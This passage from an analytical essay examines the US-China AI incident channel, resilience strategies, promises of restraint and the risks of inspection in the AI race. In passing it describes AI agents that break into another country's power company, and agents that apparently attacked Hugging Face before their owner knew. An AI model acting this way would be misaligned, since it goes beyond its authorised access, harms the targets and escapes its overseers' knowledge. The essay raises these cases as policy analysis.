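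The Chinese and US governments described the talks similarly but used different names. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

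Beijing kept using its own term. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called the arrangement an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI. The same article, citing the American administration, puts the first talks in November, although the Chinese ministry had already counted the September meeting as the first. The choice of words could matter for deterrence, because if officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, a warning not to build superintelligence no longer identifies a threshold.

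InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, noted that the White House had also given no starting date for the channel and had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, suggested that the two governments could use the November talks to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one of them failed to report.

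On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for better communication about AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

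Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents may understand each other, but their officials have no public text setting out what was agreed.

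The next formal round was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. As of 4 December, there appeared to be no public report that it had been held, delayed or cancelled. The presidents discussed AI in November, so the two governments could say they had kept their promise of another exchange. But they had not publicly settled which incidents to report or how to report them.

Even a working channel helps only if the government receiving a message has reason to believe it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington simply says it was an accident, Beijing learns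 nothing, because an attacker would say the same. But suppose Washington also supplies computer logs that 90 per cent of innocent governments could produce but only 10 per cent of attackers could fake. Beijing should then be 90 per cent confident that it was an accident. The information the two sides agree to share therefore matters more than the channel, but Triolo adds that the channel may not last unless both sides can protect sensitive information.

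A channel can also make silence alarming, just as a missing confirmation alarms the generals in the electronic mail game. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese system instead, Washington would have had nothing to report that week, and Beijing might have taken its silence for guilt. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. This requirement would shorten such delays, but it would not help while the company itself did not know the cause.

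Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a "habit of talking" between the two capitals. Routine messages would help because officials would learn from them how long an honest answer usually takes.

However, both governments describe the channel as one for incidents. It does not settle how far either country may automate its AI research, or how the other would respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that anything like an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

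### Riding out an attack

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to the race for AGI. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival gained from AI. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than to try to win the race or slow it down.

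The earlier inequality for preventive sabotage shows why this might work. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above *a*/(*sL*), where *a* is the attacker's loss from carrying out the attack, *s* is its chance of success, and *L* is its loss from falling far behind. If Washington makes American projects more resilient, it lowers *s* for a rival considering an attack. If it can counter a rival's new weapons, it lowers its own *L* and has less reason to attack first. The table uses the earlier values of *a*, 40 for covert sabotage and 400 for a missile strike.

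| Chance the attack works (*s*) | Loss if the rival gets far ahead (*L*) | Chance of danger that justifies covert sabotage | Chance of danger that justifies a missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 8% | 80% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20% | Attack never pays |
| 80% | 200 | 25% | Attack never pays |

In the last two rows, a missile strike would not be worthwhile even for a government that was certain its rival was about to succeed. The two sides do not need to agree on a threshold or know how far each other's research has got. If projects are resilient, a potential attacker only has to know that its attack would probably fail, and dispersed or hardened datacentres are easier to assess than progress inside a laboratory. But if a state protects its projects so discreetly that a rival does not notice, the rival may attack them anyway. Covert sabotage has such small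 downsides for the attacker that it can still be worthwhile in every row, so resilience is better at preventing missile strikes than minor interference.

Mazarr offers a related strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, it would become more resilient by hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating parts of its AI infrastructure, and by protecting power grids and other essential services. It would also keep several means of retaliation, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

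Mazarr's strategy depends on AI advancing gradually. He expects a series of smaller dangers, such as somebody using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm by itself. Better cybersecurity and disaster planning would help with these whatever a rival was doing. They would help less against a rival that suddenly acquired weapons nobody could counter, because keeping one's own datacentres running would not reduce *L* much. Mazarr thinks such a leap is unlikely, but a government that disagrees will not feel reassured by its own resilience.

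Two parts of the strategy also conflict. If both countries hide and scatter their AI infrastructure, each will find it harder to get the intelligence that Mazarr wants and to check limits on large datacentres. The Cold War offers a partial solution, because each side could count the other's submarines during construction without knowing where they were at sea. Governments could similarly declare how many chips they had without revealing which sites were running their most important projects. This would be difficult to combine with inspections like Shavit's, since inspectors have to reach the chips.

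Resilience is most likely to backfire while a state is still building it. Suppose a rival sees a 10 per cent chance of danger and would lose 40 by carrying out covert sabotage. If *L* is 1,000 and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working, it prevents an average loss of 80 and is worth doing. If better protection will cut that chance to 20 per cent next year, sabotage would then prevent an average loss of only 20, too little to justify it. A rival that would have been content to watch for another year now has a reason to act at once. So it is safer to add protection early, while few people expect a decisive lead, than in the middle of a crisis.

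Resilience also makes it harder for outsiders to stop a project whose owner has lost control of it, which MAIM is meant to let them do.

### Can the leading state promise restraint?

A state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not misuse a decisive lead. L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest examine this option for the United States in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They define "trampling" as using AI to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to do so even after gaining the ability. Restraint does not require the United States to slow its AI development or share its technology. They think it serves American interests because a preventive war would be very damaging even if America won.

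The rival has to believe a promise about a future that neither side has experienced. Diplomats often make promises believable through costly signals, which are acts that a government would be less likely to take if it did not mean what it said. One type is "tying hands", in which a government arranges to be worse off if it breaks its word. For example, a president might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage his reputation.

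Patell and Guest identify two reasons why such signals may fail, one of which they call the power shift problem. Suppose that Washington would lose 50 points through damage to its reputation if it broke the vow, and would gain 10 by bullying a rival today. The vow is believable today. If AI later raises the gain to 1,000, the same vow is worthless, and an aggressive government could make the vow now and break it once the gain is large enough. Voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary and made the country stronger. Foreign governments could punish the president only if they still had the power to do so.

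The type shift problem is that intentions may change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders may become more aggressive once domination looks possible. Suppose Beijing is 95 per cent sure that the present American government would hold back, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this government or a successor will change its mind before the advantage passes. Beijing can then be only 76 per cent confident that it is safe. Better information about the present government cannot raise that figure above 80 per cent.

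Because of these problems, Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", acts that would make trampling difficult or impossible. If a state cannot trample its rivals, they don't have to trust its promise not to. The measures they discuss include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for AI models, using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on war powers. But a rival would often have to check that these measures were in place. For example, a model specification that forbids attacks on other countries is reassuring only if the armed forces use a model that follows it. These guarantees can therefore require the same intrusive inspections as an agreed threshold.

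Beijing would watch American companies as well as the US government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If Beijing still thinks this way, a company that boasts of coming dominance could undo some of a president's reassurance.

Their most encouraging finding is that an adversary's uncertainty can make reassurance easier. Let *x* be the chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage at all, *y* the chance that the United States is on course for one if so, and *z* the chance that it would use the advantage to trample its rival. The danger from the rival's point of view is

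*xyz*.

If Beijing is certain about the first two, the danger is *z*. In the first row of the table above, Washington would then have to bring *z* below 50 per cent to make a missile strike unattractive, and below 5 per cent to make covert sabotage unattractive. If Beijing instead puts *x* at 60 per cent and *y* at 70 per cent, the danger is at most 42 per cent, so a missile strike is unattractive even if Beijing expects the worst of American intentions. Covert sabotage becomes unattractive once *z* is below about 12 per cent, so a promise too weak to prevent sabotage when Beijing is certain about the first two may be strong enough when it has doubts.

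A rival may also think the advantage would be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates cooperation. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, the same belief should also make China less tempted to attack. American export controls may slow China down, but they could also weaken that belief by making an American lead look more permanent. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, Washington added to these controls by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips.

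Doubt helps only when it is about the danger, since doubt about the promise raises *z* and makes matters worse. Even then, the truth may be better. If Fearon is right that AI will not make a nuclear first strike reliable, convincing Beijing of this would lower *x* and might do more good than any promise about intentions.

False reassurance does the most harm when a government believes it, because that government would then miss its last chance to stop an aggressive rival. Mazarr's pledge has a different weakness, which is that a state that promises not to attack a rival's AI projects gives up the threat on which MAIM relies. A rival that was holding back only out of fear of sabotage may then race.

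### When openness makes things worse

Openness can help an attacker find targets. If inspectors learn which sites matter most, and this raises the chance of a successful strike from 40 to 80 per cent, the danger needed to justify a missile strike falls from 100 to 50 per cent. The added risk is small for a huge datacentre that satellites have already found, and larger for one of many smaller sites that a state has spread out to protect them.

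Openness can also reveal that a threat is empty. In an earlier example, a builder that feared escalation held back if it thought its rivals had at least about a 48 per cent chance of stopping it. Suppose a capable rival would stop the project 90 per cent of the time and an incapable one 10 per cent. If the builder cannot tell which kind it faces and thinks them equally likely, it expects a 50 per cent chance of being stopped and holds back. If it can tell, it holds back only against the capable rival, so openness halves the number of cases in which deterrence works.

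The result reverses if slightly fewer rivals are capable. If 40 per cent are, a builder that cannot tell which ones expects only a 42 per cent chance of failure and goes ahead every time. Openness would then deter it in 40 per cent of cases instead of none. When most threats look like bluffs, a state with real means of sabotage should want its rival to know about them, provided it can show them without revealing its methods. A bluffing state should want to keep its rival uncertain.

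The most dangerous fact for an inspection to reveal may be that a rival will soon have a decisive advantage, because this gives a state a reason to attack before then. In the example with *x* at 60 per cent and *y* at 70 per cent, suppose that Beijing puts *z* at 60 per cent. It then estimates the danger at about 25 per cent, which is too low to justify a missile strike. If an inspection proves that a decisive advantage is possible and that an American laboratory is about to achieve it, the estimate rises to 60 per cent, which is high enough.

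A builder in that position would want to refuse inspection. But if every builder with a harmless project admits inspectors, refusing is itself a sign of danger, so it won't keep the builder's secret. Inspections are therefore safest if they begin while all the projects are far from the threshold, when nobody has much to hide and a rival that dislikes what it finds still has time to negotiate.
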